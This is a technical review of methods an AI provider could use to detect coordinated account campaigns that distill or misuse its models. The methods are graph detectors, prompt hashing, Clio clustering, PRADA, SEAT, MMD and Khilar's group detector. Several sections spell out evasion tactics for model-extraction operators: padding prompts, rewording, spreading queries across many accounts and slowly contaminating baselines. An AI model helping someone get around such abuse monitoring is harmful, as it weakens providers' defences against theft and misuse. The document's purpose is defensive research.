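Fu and colleagues also ran HyperVision for six to eight hours on two older attack datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-DDoS2019. Its F1 was above 0.95, so short replays can't be the whole explanation. However, *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of the field, criticises CIC-IDS2017 because its attacks and ordinary traffic are unrealistically separated in time.

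### What happened when others tested it?

Other researchers got much worse results, though most of them were comparing HyperVision with a detector of their own. In *MalMoE*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on five datasets and found an average F1 of 0.70, which fell to 0.63 when they altered the test traffic to imitate changes over time. They had even picked the alarm threshold using the test data, which favours HyperVision. They call its performance "extremely unstable" because it depends on carefully tuned settings.

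However, Tan and colleagues' test did not faithfully reproduce the original. It used summaries of flows instead of individual packets, and Fu and colleagues calculate that HyperVision's graph retains at least 2.37 times as much information as such summaries. One of the datasets was also a poor test for a detector that looks for unusual behaviour, because 99.7% of its flows were malicious.

*FlowXpert* (2025) reports a test of HyperVision's official code on traffic from the same archive as the Tokyo data, this time without removing anything. HyperVision caught 51% of the malicious traffic on a day in 2021 and 78% on a day in 2023, but wrongly flagged about 42% of the benign traffic on both days. At the 2021 error rates, a detector checking a million accounts, 1,000 of which belonged to campaigns, would flag about 412,000 innocent accounts and 505 guilty ones.

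This test has a flaw too. The traffic involved so many addresses that HyperVision used up 256 GB of memory, so the researchers gave it only a sample, which may have made the results worse. *Where to Sample* (2024) describes two detectors, one of them partly derived from HyperVision, that compute their features from every packet and sample only the resulting records. It calls tracking every packet fundamental to a high detection rate. An AI provider should likewise be wary of running such a detector on a sample of its log, but it may not need to sample, since API requests are far less numerous than packets on a backbone.

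Detectors trained on labels also struggle with real traffic. FlowXpert's detector, for example, caught 96% of malicious traffic on the day it was trained and 9% about three weeks later. Ordinary traffic also changes within a day. Tan and colleagues measured a week of backbone traffic and found up to four times as many flows in the afternoon as before dawn. API traffic presumably has a similar daily cycle, and a new model release can change that traffic overnight.

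### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

High scores on traffic benchmarks can be misleading because some of the attacks in them are very easy to recognise. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven popular datasets by hand in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* and found questionable design choices in all of them. They describe six recurring problems, including attacks that hardly vary, wrong labels, and features that identify an attack for reasons unrelated to how it works.

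In the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, every denial-of-service attack (an attempt to overload a server) requests the same web page. In 97% of these flows, the replies total about 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurs in the benign traffic. Flood and colleagues repeated an experiment on this data with LUCID, a neural network that uses 100 features. A much simpler classifier with three features matched its F1 score of 0.997. LUCID may still be better on realistic traffic, but we can't tell from this dataset.

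*Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) reviewed papers that had used the same dataset and found that no two reported the same mix of traffic classes, which makes their results hard to compare. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, incorrectly built flows and labelling errors among the problems that users had reported. According to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), CIC-IDS2017 remains one of the most used benchmarks. That paper's cleaned version of the dataset has 1.7 million flows, but only 104 are from attacks on websites and 36 from infiltration.

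These criticisms weaken the evidence from HyperVision's long test, which used CIC-IDS2017, but apply less to its 80 new datasets. They also weaken the case against HyperVision, because four of the five datasets Tan and colleagues used are versions of ones Flood and colleagues criticise. So HyperVision detects many kinds of attack in the conditions its designers chose, but its accuracy on unfiltered traffic is uncertain.

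### Every request goes to the same place

Nobody appears to have published a test of HyperVision on an AI provider's log, so we have to infer from its design how it would behave there. HyperVision doesn't use the content of messages, so it works the same way whether that content is encrypted or readable by the provider. The provider also has cleaner metadata than a network monitor, since it knows exactly how much text each request contained.

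The histograms should transfer fairly well. A provider could count an account's requests by prompt length and by the gap since the previous request. Two accounts that run the same script would probably have similar histograms, unless the operator varied the script's behaviour. However, an account with only four requests has too few for a useful histogram.

The graph is the real problem. On an internet backbone, many machines contact many others, but API requests all have the same target. If the nodes are accounts and the service they contact, the graph is a *star*, with the service in the middle and every account attached only to it. If we treat each request as a short flow, HyperVision's steps then go wrong one after another:

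- *Merging.* An account with fewer than about 20 requests doesn't have enough for an edge of its own. But its requests share a destination with everyone else's, so HyperVision would merge them with those of other light users. The 4,000 accounts that sent OpenAI four suspicious prompts each would end up in the same edge as thousands of innocent customers, with one request's size and timing representing them all.
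- *Component filter.* The whole graph is a single component, so there are no others to compare it with.
- *Pre-clustering.* Every account has the same neighbour, so features that count neighbours can't distinguish one account from another.
- *Vertex cover.* The service touches every edge and is the only critical vertex. K-means would sort the entire customer base into ten clusters.

HyperVision would still compare the accounts' request sizes and timing, but the graph would add nothing.

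A star-shaped graph can sometimes be useful. Malware often makes hundreds of infected computers report to one command server. HyperVision detected such servers in its tests because the network contained many other servers, and the command servers' connections differed from those of an ordinary popular website. An AI provider can't make that comparison because it sees only connections to itself. It also doesn't see what an operator does elsewhere, such as sending the scam messages that a model wrote.

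### Would more nodes help?

A provider could restore a many-to-many graph by making addresses, cards and devices into nodes, as in the account graphs described earlier. Groups of similar prompts could also be nodes, though the detector would then need prompt content as well as metadata. Each edge would summarize one account's use of one resource with histograms of the requests involved.

HyperVision's component filter might then find some campaigns. If 1,000 accounts share a pool of cards and nothing connects them to other customers, they form a component very different from the usual one customer with one card. But if every account in a campaign has its own card, address and device, HyperVision labels them all as benign in the first step and excludes them from later steps.

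Popular addresses cause the opposite problem by joining most customers into one giant component. HyperVision would keep that component because it is unusual, but its later steps would have to find the campaign among nearly all the provider's customers.

The vertex cover would probably select heavily shared resources, which is useful. If 40 accounts share one card, selecting the card covers all 40 edges with one vertex instead of 40. K-means would then compare the accounts that use the card. Unfortunately, the distance term gives higher scores to edges that differ from the rest, while a campaign's accounts often stand out because they are alike. Suppose 30 campaign accounts and five unrelated customers use the same VPN exit. If the campaign accounts all send similar requests, they will lie close to a cluster centre, and the unrelated customers may have large distances instead.

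The number of flows can make up for this, because 30 similar accounts have more requests together than any one of them. But this only works if the pre-clustering puts them in the same group, and it compares how many connections their nodes have, not whether they share them. Two accounts with three cards each look alike in this respect even if they have no cards in common. Dense-subgraph methods such as FRAUDAR measure shared resources directly, so they seem a better fit for an account graph.

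### Bursts and steady campaigns

The loss would also need new settings, because it treats long-lasting patterns as benign. This is reasonable on a network, where a scan or flood is often over in seconds and a legitimate service runs all day, but a campaign against an AI model can last for weeks.

Suppose a provider measures time in days instead of seconds but keeps the same weights and threshold, and the pre-clustering puts each campaign's requests into one group. This example again leaves out the distance term.

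| Group of requests | Requests | Days | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against OpenAI, at its peak | 16,000 | 2 | 22.7 |
| Alibaba campaign against Claude | 28.8 million | 45 | 19.6 |
| One average account from the Alibaba campaign | 1,150 | 45 | −5.2 |
| A legitimate customer's one-day batch job | 1 million | 1 | 33.4 |

Both campaigns have a loss above the threshold of 10, but the campaign with 16,000 requests has a higher loss than the one with 1,800 times as many. A company that summarises a million documents in a day has a higher loss than either. If the Alibaba campaign had continued at the same rate, its loss would have dropped below 10 after about 66 days. The row for a single account shows how much the loss depends on grouping the accounts correctly.

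The unit of time is also arbitrary. If the provider measured time in hours, the Alibaba campaign would score about −498. Dropping the time term would avoid this, but then the provider's largest long-standing customers would have the highest scores. The provider can't tell from unlabelled logs which setting is right, because the logs don't identify which large groups are campaigns.

HyperVision's loss is therefore better suited to sudden misuse, such as the two-day rise in extraction attempts that OpenAI saw or a reseller's new accounts starting work within hours of a ban. Even then, the provider would need a way to tell a campaign from a product launch. Steady collection over several weeks, spread across accounts no busier than an ordinary developer's, is close to the worst case for it.

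### BotMiner's two questions

*BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) describes an older detector that works better when all traffic goes to a single destination. It searched for botnets by grouping machines once by how they communicated and again by what suspicious things they did. A machine that belonged to a group of each kind was a likely bot, especially if the two groups shared many members.

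To record "who is talking to whom", BotMiner combines all the flows from one machine to the same destination and port in a day. It describes them by the distributions of four quantities: flows per hour, packets per flow, bytes per packet and bytes per second. Each distribution has 13 bins, which makes 52 numbers. BotMiner then groups connections with similar numbers, even if they go to different destinations, so two bots that report to different command servers can end up in the same group.

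To record "who is doing what", separate monitors look for activities such as scanning, sending spam and downloading programs. BotMiner groups machines that did similar things, for example by scanning the same ports. If A is a group based on activity and C is a group based on communication, each machine in both receives

w × |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|,

where w is a weight for the activity and the fraction is the Jaccard similarity of the two groups, the machines in both divided by the machines in either. A machine's score is the sum of these terms over all its groups, plus similar terms for overlaps between different kinds of suspicious activity.

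A provider could use the same formula. Suppose 60 accounts constantly reach their usage limits, and 50 of them belong to a group of 200 accounts with very similar request patterns. With a weight of 1, each of the 50 receives 50 / 210, or about 0.24. If only three of the 60 belonged to a group of 5,000 people who use the same popular software, each of the three would receive 3 / 5,057, or about 0.0006.

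Gu and colleagues ran BotMiner for ten days on a university network and added recordings of eight botnets to one day's traffic. It detected all eight, and in six of them it found every bot. The largest botnet had 259 bots, but its recording contained only the bots' traffic with their command server, so the researchers assumed that the monitors would have noticed the bots' scanning. For that botnet, the test shows that BotMiner could group the bots by their communication, but not that it would have detected them without that assumption.

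On the ten days without added botnets, BotMiner wrongly flagged an average of about 0.5% of the machines, and at most 1% on any day. The network had fewer than 900 active machines a day, so this came to 37 false alarms in total. At the same rate, a provider with a million active accounts would have about 4,700 false alarms a day. The prototype treated any overlap between the two kinds of group as suspicious, and a provider could reduce false alarms by requiring a larger overlap.

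The communication half of BotMiner seems to transfer well. It compares how accounts behave, so it doesn't matter that they all contact the same service. The 52 numbers could describe the distributions of requests per hour, prompt length, response length and the time between requests. Many innocent customers would have similar patterns because they use the same software, so BotMiner also needs the activity half.

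The activity half is harder to replace. BotMiner doesn't need examples of botnets, but its monitors rely on existing knowledge of what attacks look like. Scanning thousands of addresses is suspicious whoever does it, but asking a model for programming help is not. API metadata offers only weaker signs, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage. A provider that reads prompts has more evidence to use.

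Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can evade BotMiner by acting very slowly or giving every bot a different task. They argue that these tactics make a botnet less useful. Both may hinder a distiller less. A distiller can have each account ask about a different subject and combine the answers afterwards.

### An experiment that would test the transfer

A provider could test much of this on its own logs by planting simulated campaigns in several months of real traffic, much as Khilar planted queries in chat data. Each campaign would have 1,000 accounts and a million requests. Some campaigns would finish in a day, others in a week or 45 days. The accounts would share cards and addresses in some campaigns and have their own in others.

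The provider could then run HyperVision on the star graph, on a graph with resources as nodes and on one with prompt groups as nodes. It would have to choose the settings using earlier months and then keep them fixed. If the star graph is as serious a problem as it seems, HyperVision should do no better on that graph than a detector that scores each account separately. If the time term is a problem, HyperVision should catch fewer of the 45-day campaigns than of the one-day campaigns, even when the accounts share just as many resources.

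BotMiner should run on the same logs, and so should a much simpler method, such as counting the accounts on each card. If the simple count does as well, the provider doesn't need the more complicated detectors. The product launches and batch jobs should stay in the data, because a detector that works only without them would be of little use. The simulated campaigns also need to vary in their prompts, request sizes and timing. Otherwise a detector might identify them by a fixed feature of the simulation, like the web page's 11,595-byte reply.

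## What does reading the prompts add?

Prompts are much better evidence of what an account is doing than metadata is. A provider that reads them can look for accounts sending the same words, group prompts by meaning, or test whether a batch of traffic differs from the normal mix.

### Accounts that send the same words

A *hash function* turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. A provider that hashes every prompt can find exact copies across millions of accounts by sorting the numbers. But one extra comma changes the number completely, so this method misses prompts that put different questions into the same template.

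The provider can compare short pieces of text instead to find near-copies. Suppose two accounts send the same 200 words of instructions, each followed by a different 30-word problem. Each prompt contains 226 overlapping five-word sequences, and 196 of them lie inside the instructions. The two prompts share 196 of 256 distinct sequences, a Jaccard similarity of 0.77.

Comparing every pair of prompts this way would take far too long. A technique called *MinHash* avoids it:

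1. Hash all the five-word sequences in a prompt and keep only the smallest number.
2. Repeat with 100 different hash functions, which gives 100 numbers per prompt. For each function, the chance that two prompts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, J.
3. Divide the 100 numbers into 20 groups of five, and compare two prompts only if they agree on all five numbers in at least one group.

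A pair of prompts with similarity J has a 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰ chance of passing the last step. This is 99.8% for the two prompts above and 0.02% for two prompts with a similarity of 0.1.

The campaign with 151 million exchanges, whose accounts all sent one fixed prompt, should have been an easy target for this method. Khilar notes that each account sent several hundred requests a day. Short templates are harder to detect. If two prompts share a ten-word opening and then differ for 100 words, their similarity is only 0.03. The provider could hash the opening separately, but that would also match every customer whose prompts start with a common phrase.

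Popular templates cause the same problem as popular addresses. A software product may send identical instructions from thousands of customers' accounts, so a rare template has to count for more than a common one. Rewording is a bigger problem, because a language model can do it at almost no cost. Replacing every fifth word leaves no five-word sequence intact, so the similarity falls to zero even if the meaning hasn't changed.

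### Clio and prompts with similar meanings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The provider can treat each list as a point in space and look for clusters. Requests for the same thing should be close together even if they are worded differently.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. The Clio system lets staff see what people use Claude for without reading their conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them with K-means. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster, and Clio arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

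Clio normally also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster whose description contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how such a system might leak private information, gives 50 chats as an example minimum cluster size.

Anthropic turns off both of these protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse, so results can be linked to individual accounts and a small number of authorised employees may read the conversations in a suspicious cluster. Clio greatly reduces how much staff have to read, but they still read some conversations during an investigation.

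Tamkin and colleagues report three cases of abuse that Clio helped uncover:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic removed the accounts after an investigation found that they were coordinated.
- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic says it banned them for coordinating, since it doesn't generally ban an account for a single violation of this kind.
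- Several accounts with a large amount of traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

Several of these attempts used formats that would have evaded simple text matching. This is the best public evidence that clustering prompts can expose real campaigns, including one made up of harmless-looking requests. But the paper doesn't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent or how many campaigns Clio missed.

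Clio's reported accuracy is for identifying topics, not coordinated misuse. On 19,476 artificial conversations, it recovered the correct broad topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A provider also needs to know whether a cluster about search-engine keywords comes from one operator or 500 marketing consultants, which the topic doesn't show. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone.

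Clio is cheap enough to run often. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. But if a campaign made up 0.01% of traffic, a sample of that size would contain only about ten of its conversations, which would probably be hidden in a larger cluster.

### PRADA and SEAT

Researchers used queries to detect model copying well before large language models became common. Most of their detectors examined one account at a time and were built for image classifiers.

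*PRADA* (2018) is based on the observation that an attacker's queries are spaced differently from an ordinary customer's, because the attacker chooses them to learn as much as possible. For each new image, the detector measures the distance to the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class. After 100 such measurements, it tests whether the distances follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), as an ordinary customer's are expected to, and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

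On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks within 130 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a model that recognises road signs, a threshold strict enough to catch every attack also raised many false alarms for a simulated car that sent successive photos of the same sign. An attacker could avoid detection by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries.

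The paper acknowledges that an attacker can defeat PRADA by spreading its queries over enough accounts. In Khilar's simulated campaigns, accounts averaged 33 queries a week, so PRADA would take about three weeks to start testing them. It would never test an account that sends four prompts and stops. *D-ADD* (2025) adds that PRADA misses later attacks that use ordinary images from other datasets, because the distances between those images look normal.

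SEAT looks for accounts that send many similar queries. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), it measures similarity with a neural network trained to withstand attempts to disguise the queries. On images, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of ordinary accounts, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Needing more accounts is a weak deterrent if a reseller can supply 20,000.

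*FDINet* (2023) found that queries produced by the same copying strategy deviate from a model's training data in similar ways, so a provider can compare two customers' queries to test whether the customers are working together.

### Does a batch of traffic look normal?

A provider can also pool the prompts of many accounts and check whether the pool as a whole looks unusual. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) does this with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a statistic that compares two sets of embeddings. One set comes from a window of new traffic and the other from a batch of past prompts that the provider believes are innocent.

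The calculation needs a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two prompts. Liu and colleagues use k(x, y) = exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between the two prompts' embeddings and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The result is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. They average the results for four values of σ to avoid depending on a single one.

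If the window contains prompts x₁ to xₘ and the batch of past prompts contains y₁ to yₙ, then

MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a prompt with itself. MMD² is the average similarity within the window, plus the average similarity within the past traffic, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

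Suppose pairs of ordinary prompts have an average similarity of 0.5. If the window also contains ordinary prompts, all three averages are 0.5 and MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If the window contains only a distiller's mathematics prompts, they might have an average similarity of 0.7 to each other and 0.4 to the past traffic. MMD² is then 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.4.

Real samples never give exactly zero, so the detector needs a threshold:

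1. Draw two batches of 1,500 prompts from past innocent traffic and calculate their MMD². Do this 1,000 times.
2. Set the threshold so that 95% of the results fall below it.
3. Compare each new window of 1,500 prompts with 20 batches of past traffic, average the 20 results, and raise an alarm if the average is above the threshold.

False alarms occurred in only 0.3% of innocent windows, rather than the expected 5%, because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used one comparison instead of 20, the rate rose to 5.3%.

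### Fourteen simulated attacks

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 pairs of attack and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published ways of copying a model. Some were medical questions, some were reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, and the rest came from Wikipedia text. The normal queries mostly came from the dataset for the copied model's task, such as classifying film reviews, but for the medical attack they were real medical questions to ChatGPT.

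The researchers adapted PRADA, SEAT and other detectors to work on the same windows. The table shows how often each raised an alarm, in percent. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the queries lie from the centre of past traffic, taking into account how spread out that traffic is.

| Detector | No attack | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 |
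| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

The older detectors did much worse in their original form. PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of ordinary users and 15.0% of attackers. Much of the improvement in the adapted versions came from flagging deviations in either direction, because an attacker's text prompts can be more varied or more repetitive than an ordinary user's.

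MMD detects small attacks poorly because the signal shrinks with the square of the attack's share of the window. In the example above, a window with 10% distillation prompts has an expected MMD² of 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004, and one with 5% has 0.001. Larger windows help because random variation shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to window size. On five of the pairs, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised the detection rate for 5% attacks from 1.2% to 74.4%.

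By the same reasoning, an attack with half the share of queries needs a window about four times as large. To detect a campaign that sends 0.1% of the queries as reliably as one that sends 5%, the provider would need 2,500 times as many queries, or 3.75 million per window. A large provider has that much traffic, but with a window that large, even a tiny change in what ordinary customers ask could trigger a false alarm.

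Khilar's results suggest that such changes are already a problem in small windows. Khilar ran the same test on weekly chat traffic with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. The test raised false alarms 11.6% of the time and caught 60% of the mathematics campaigns. Khilar's innocent windows came from later weeks, when people asked about different topics, whereas Liu and colleagues drew theirs from the same datasets as the past traffic, so the mix of topics hardly changed.

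The choice of normal queries also made some attacks easy to detect. MMD caught the template-wrapped questions every time, even at a 5% share, but the normal queries in that test were the same kind of question without the template. When the attacker sent Wikipedia text and normal users asked reading-comprehension questions, MMD caught 4% of the attacks at a 5% share and 61% at a 10% share.

An alarm also doesn't identify the accounts responsible. The provider could remove one account at a time from the window and see which removals lower the score most. But if 50 accounts each sent 30 prompts, no single removal would make much difference.

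### Finding accounts whose topics shift together

Khilar's detector does pick out accounts. It is meant for cases in which metadata can't link them and the provider has only their queries. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and Khilar treated each scrambled network address as one account. Khilar designed the detector on 56 weeks of conversations, then fixed every setting and ran it once on 17 later weeks.

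Each week, the detector pools the accounts that sent at least ten queries and takes five steps:

1. It combines the embeddings of an account's queries into a *fingerprint*, a list of numbers that shows which topics the account keeps returning to.
2. It subtracts what the previous four weeks of traffic would predict and rescales the result, so that asking about a popular topic doesn't count as unusual.
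3. It compares all the accounts and gives each a weight, which is largest for accounts whose fingerprints deviate strongly in the same direction. (Mathematically, the weights are the top eigenvector of the matrix of comparisons.) The smallest set of accounts that holds half the total weight becomes the suspected group.
4. It measures how concentrated the group's queries are on a broad scale, which reflects shared topics, and on a fine scale, which reflects near-copies. The score is the logarithm of the first minus the logarithm of the second.
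5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in about 99% of past windows.

An operator can try to defeat the third step by *padding*, which means mixing ordinary prompts into every account. Suppose each of 50 campaign accounts deviates from normal by 2 units toward mathematics. The group's strength in the comparison is 50 × 2² = 200. A student who asks only about chemistry deviates by 10 units and has a strength of 10² = 100, so the detector selects the campaign. If half of each campaign account's prompts are padding, its deviation drops to 1 and the group's strength to 50, so the detector selects the student instead.

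Khilar's remedy, called *hollowing*, scales all deviations to the same length and ignores each account's comparison with itself. The deviations of the campaign's accounts still point in the same direction, so the group has a strength of 49, while the student's account matches no other and drops to 0.

### What did it catch?

In the test on the 17 later weeks, each campaign again had 50 accounts with typical query volumes. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each version raised an alarm. The basic version has no hollowing. The many-group version uses hollowing but scores up to 20 candidate groups instead of one.

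| Traffic | Basic | Hollowed | Many-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics prompts from a training dataset | 86 | 100 | 97 |
| The same, half padding | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Real users' prompts, with extra mathematics | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Random prompts from real users | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling the accounts catches far more campaigns than monitoring each account separately, which caught almost nothing, but it helps mainly when a campaign has a narrow subject. On data from the earlier weeks, the basic version caught 93% of mathematics campaigns and 62% of programming campaigns, but only 1% of those that used a broad set of instructions.

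When the basic version raised an alarm on the earlier weeks, at least 94% of the accounts in the suspected group belonged to the campaign, but the group contained only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts. An operator could also choose which accounts the detector found. When Khilar gave the most distinctive queries to five accounts, the basic version flagged those five and none of the other 45. Hollowing still flagged about half of the remaining accounts.

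### How small a campaign can it find?

The campaign's accounts usually made up between 14% and 50% of each pool. In a further test on whole weeks, the pools had up to 469 accounts, which lowered the campaign's share to as little as about 11%, and the hollowed version still caught every unpadded campaign. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near 1%. A real campaign's share of a large provider's customers is probably much smaller still.

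When a campaign makes up a small share of accounts, the detector misses it mostly because it selects the wrong group. Khilar built pools of up to 10,000 accounts by combining different weeks. With 50 campaign accounts among 10,000, the basic version caught nothing, but those 50 accounts always exceeded the threshold when Khilar scored them directly. The detector had selected a different group, because some ordinary users in a large population also move together.

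Checking up to 20 groups solved much of this. This version found at least 93% of unpadded campaigns in pools of up to 10,000 accounts, but only with thresholds chosen using the test data, which a provider can't do. With thresholds set in advance, its false-alarm rate was at least 5%.

Splitting the customers into smaller pools doesn't help if it also splits the campaign. In 352 tests where each pool contained one campaign account, every detector failed. The provider would have to choose pools that keep a campaign's accounts together. Shared resources might help it do that, but this method is meant to work without them.

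### What does it cost to avoid detection?

An operator can avoid these detectors by sending prompts that look more like those of ordinary users, but such prompts may be less useful. To measure this effect, Khilar trained a small language model on the answers that each campaign would have collected and tested it on school mathematics problems. The model solved 3.5% of them before training, and the table shows its improvement after 3,000 queries.

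| Campaign | Improvement (percentage points) | Caught by the hollowed version |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics dataset | 10.4 | 100% |
| The same, half padding | 7.6 | 50–57% |
| Problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | almost never |
| Real users' prompts, with extra mathematics | 2.2 | at most 4% |

Every campaign that evaded all the detectors lost at least 58% of the improvement. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. When they chose attack queries that looked more like normal traffic, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. At shares of 10% and above, MMD still detected every attack.

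An operator can make up for padding by sending more queries. A half-padded campaign of 10,000 queries improved the small model by 12.1 points, more than the unpadded campaign of 3,000 did. Fully disguised campaigns ran short of usable prompts. Khilar used a small 2024 model to rewrite 5,000 mathematics problems in the style of real users, and only 395 passed as genuine. Today's models could probably do much better, which would make evasion easier.

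The effect of padding also depends on what the trained model already knows. Khilar repeated the test with a model that had some mathematical skill but hadn't learned the expected answer format. It gained about 10 points from 100 queries, and padding did not reduce that gain. The results come from small models and 400 test problems, so the 4.4-point improvement is only about 18 more correct answers, and the 58% figure is a rough indication at best.

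Khilar also calculates how much an operator could collect if the provider already knew which accounts to watch. If a share p of ordinary prompts are about the subject the operator wants, then among n prompts it can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

extra ones before an ideal test would notice, where α is the false-alarm rate. In the chat data, 1.48% of prompts were about mathematics. Over twelve weeks, the 50 accounts send 19,680 prompts, of which about 291 would be mathematical anyway. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator could add about 51. Sending four times as many prompts would only double that number. The provider usually doesn't know which accounts to watch, though, so the operator can get away with more.

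Even quick detection does not prevent all the damage. The hollowed version typically caught an unpadded campaign in its first week, but by then the campaign had collected 1,640 answers, enough to improve the small model by 8.8 points.

### A customer who looks like a distiller

Khilar stresses that the detector finds groups of accounts whose topics have shifted together, whatever their purpose. Accounts that a company uses to test Claude or ChatGPT on a standard set of mathematics problems also fit that description. When Khilar simulated such a test with ten accounts, the three versions of the detector raised an alarm 87 to 100% of the time, about as often as they did for distillation. With three accounts, the hollowed version raised an alarm 34% of the time, and the other two did so about 90% of the time.

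The score was designed to detect something closer to distillation. Khilar expected a distiller's prompts to share a topic but contain few near-copies, because people who build training data remove duplicates. The experiments didn't support this. Exact repeats lowered the basic version's detection rate only from 79% to 73%, and that version caught questions written by people more often than machine-generated ones.

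Better analysis of the same queries cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose a legitimate team whose queries are indistinguishable from a campaign's is active in one week out of ten. A detector that catches the campaign half the time must also flag the team in half of the team's active weeks, which gives false alarms in 5% of all weeks. To keep false alarms to 1%, the detector can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. Khilar proves that, in general, if such a team is active in a share π of weeks, no test with a false-alarm rate of α can catch more than α / π of campaigns.

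A provider can't tell from the prompts alone what somebody plans to do with the answers, but it might resolve some cases by asking the customer or by checking whether the ten accounts openly belong to one company.

### Which methods need a clean sample?

Hashing, Clio and the detectors that Liu and Khilar built all work without labels, but some of them need traffic that the provider knows or assumes to be free of campaigns.

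| Method | Does it need clean traffic? | What does it produce? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | no | accounts that share wording |
| Clio | no | clusters of similar conversations |
| PRADA | yes, to set the threshold | an alarm about one account |
| SEAT, adapted | yes, to set the threshold | an alarm about a window |
| MMD | yes, for comparison and the threshold | an alarm about a window |
| Khilar's detector | yes, for comparison and the threshold | a short list of accounts |

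Clio and hashing avoid the requirement because they only group similar prompts. Staff then have to work out which groups are suspicious.

A provider that has never identified a campaign can't be sure that its past traffic is clean. The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, longer than the four weeks that Khilar's detector uses for comparison. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of attack queries in the supposedly innocent sample. At 1% contamination, MMD caught 31% of attacks that made up 5% of a window's queries, down from about 60%. At 10% contamination, it flagged 94% of innocent windows but none of the windows in which 10% of the queries were attacks, because those windows matched the contaminated sample.

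An operator can deliberately raise the detection threshold by starting a campaign slowly. When Khilar's simulated campaign grew gradually over the eight weeks before the test, the hollowed version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the many-group version's fell from 89% to zero. A longer history offers little protection, because a campaign present in more than 1% of past windows can push up a threshold set to exceed 99% of past scores.

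Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of older traffic alongside the recent weeks. In the earlier data, this raised the basic version's detection rate against a slow start from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2% because customers' interests had changed since the copy was made.

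## Can structure and content together reveal a ring that neither reveals alone?

A careful operator's accounts might share resources only slightly more often than unrelated accounts do, and their prompts might be only slightly more alike. A provider that analysed shared resources and prompts separately could dismiss both signals as noise. Statisticians have worked out when combining two weak signals helps, at least for idealised data.

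### Two weak signals in one graph

Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, analysed a recipe for random data. It secretly divides n accounts into two groups of about equal size, then generates two kinds of evidence:

- *Links.* Two accounts have an edge with probability (d + λ√d) / n if they belong to the same group and (d − λ√d) / n if they don't. Here d is the average number of edges per account, and λ measures how strongly edges favour an account's own group.
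- *Features.* Each account has p numbers, which might describe its prompts. Every number is random noise plus a tiny shift, which has opposite signs in the two groups. The parameter μ sets the size of the shifts, and γ = n / p.

A detector sees the links and features but not the groups. It can beat random guessing if

λ² + μ² / γ > 1,

and no detector can if the sum is below 1. The first term measures the graph signal and the second the feature signal. Deshpande and colleagues derived this threshold with a non-rigorous method from physics and proved it for graphs with many edges per account. Lu and Sen (2020), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Model*, proved it whenever accounts average more than one edge.

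Suppose a million accounts average 25 edges each and λ is 0.8. An average account then has 14.5 edges within its own group and 10.5 to the other, and the graph term is 0.64. If there are also a million features and μ is 0.7, the feature term is 0.49. Each term is below 1, so the provider cannot beat guessing using the links or the features alone, however much computing power it has. The terms sum to 1.13, which is above 1, so the provider can beat guessing by using both.

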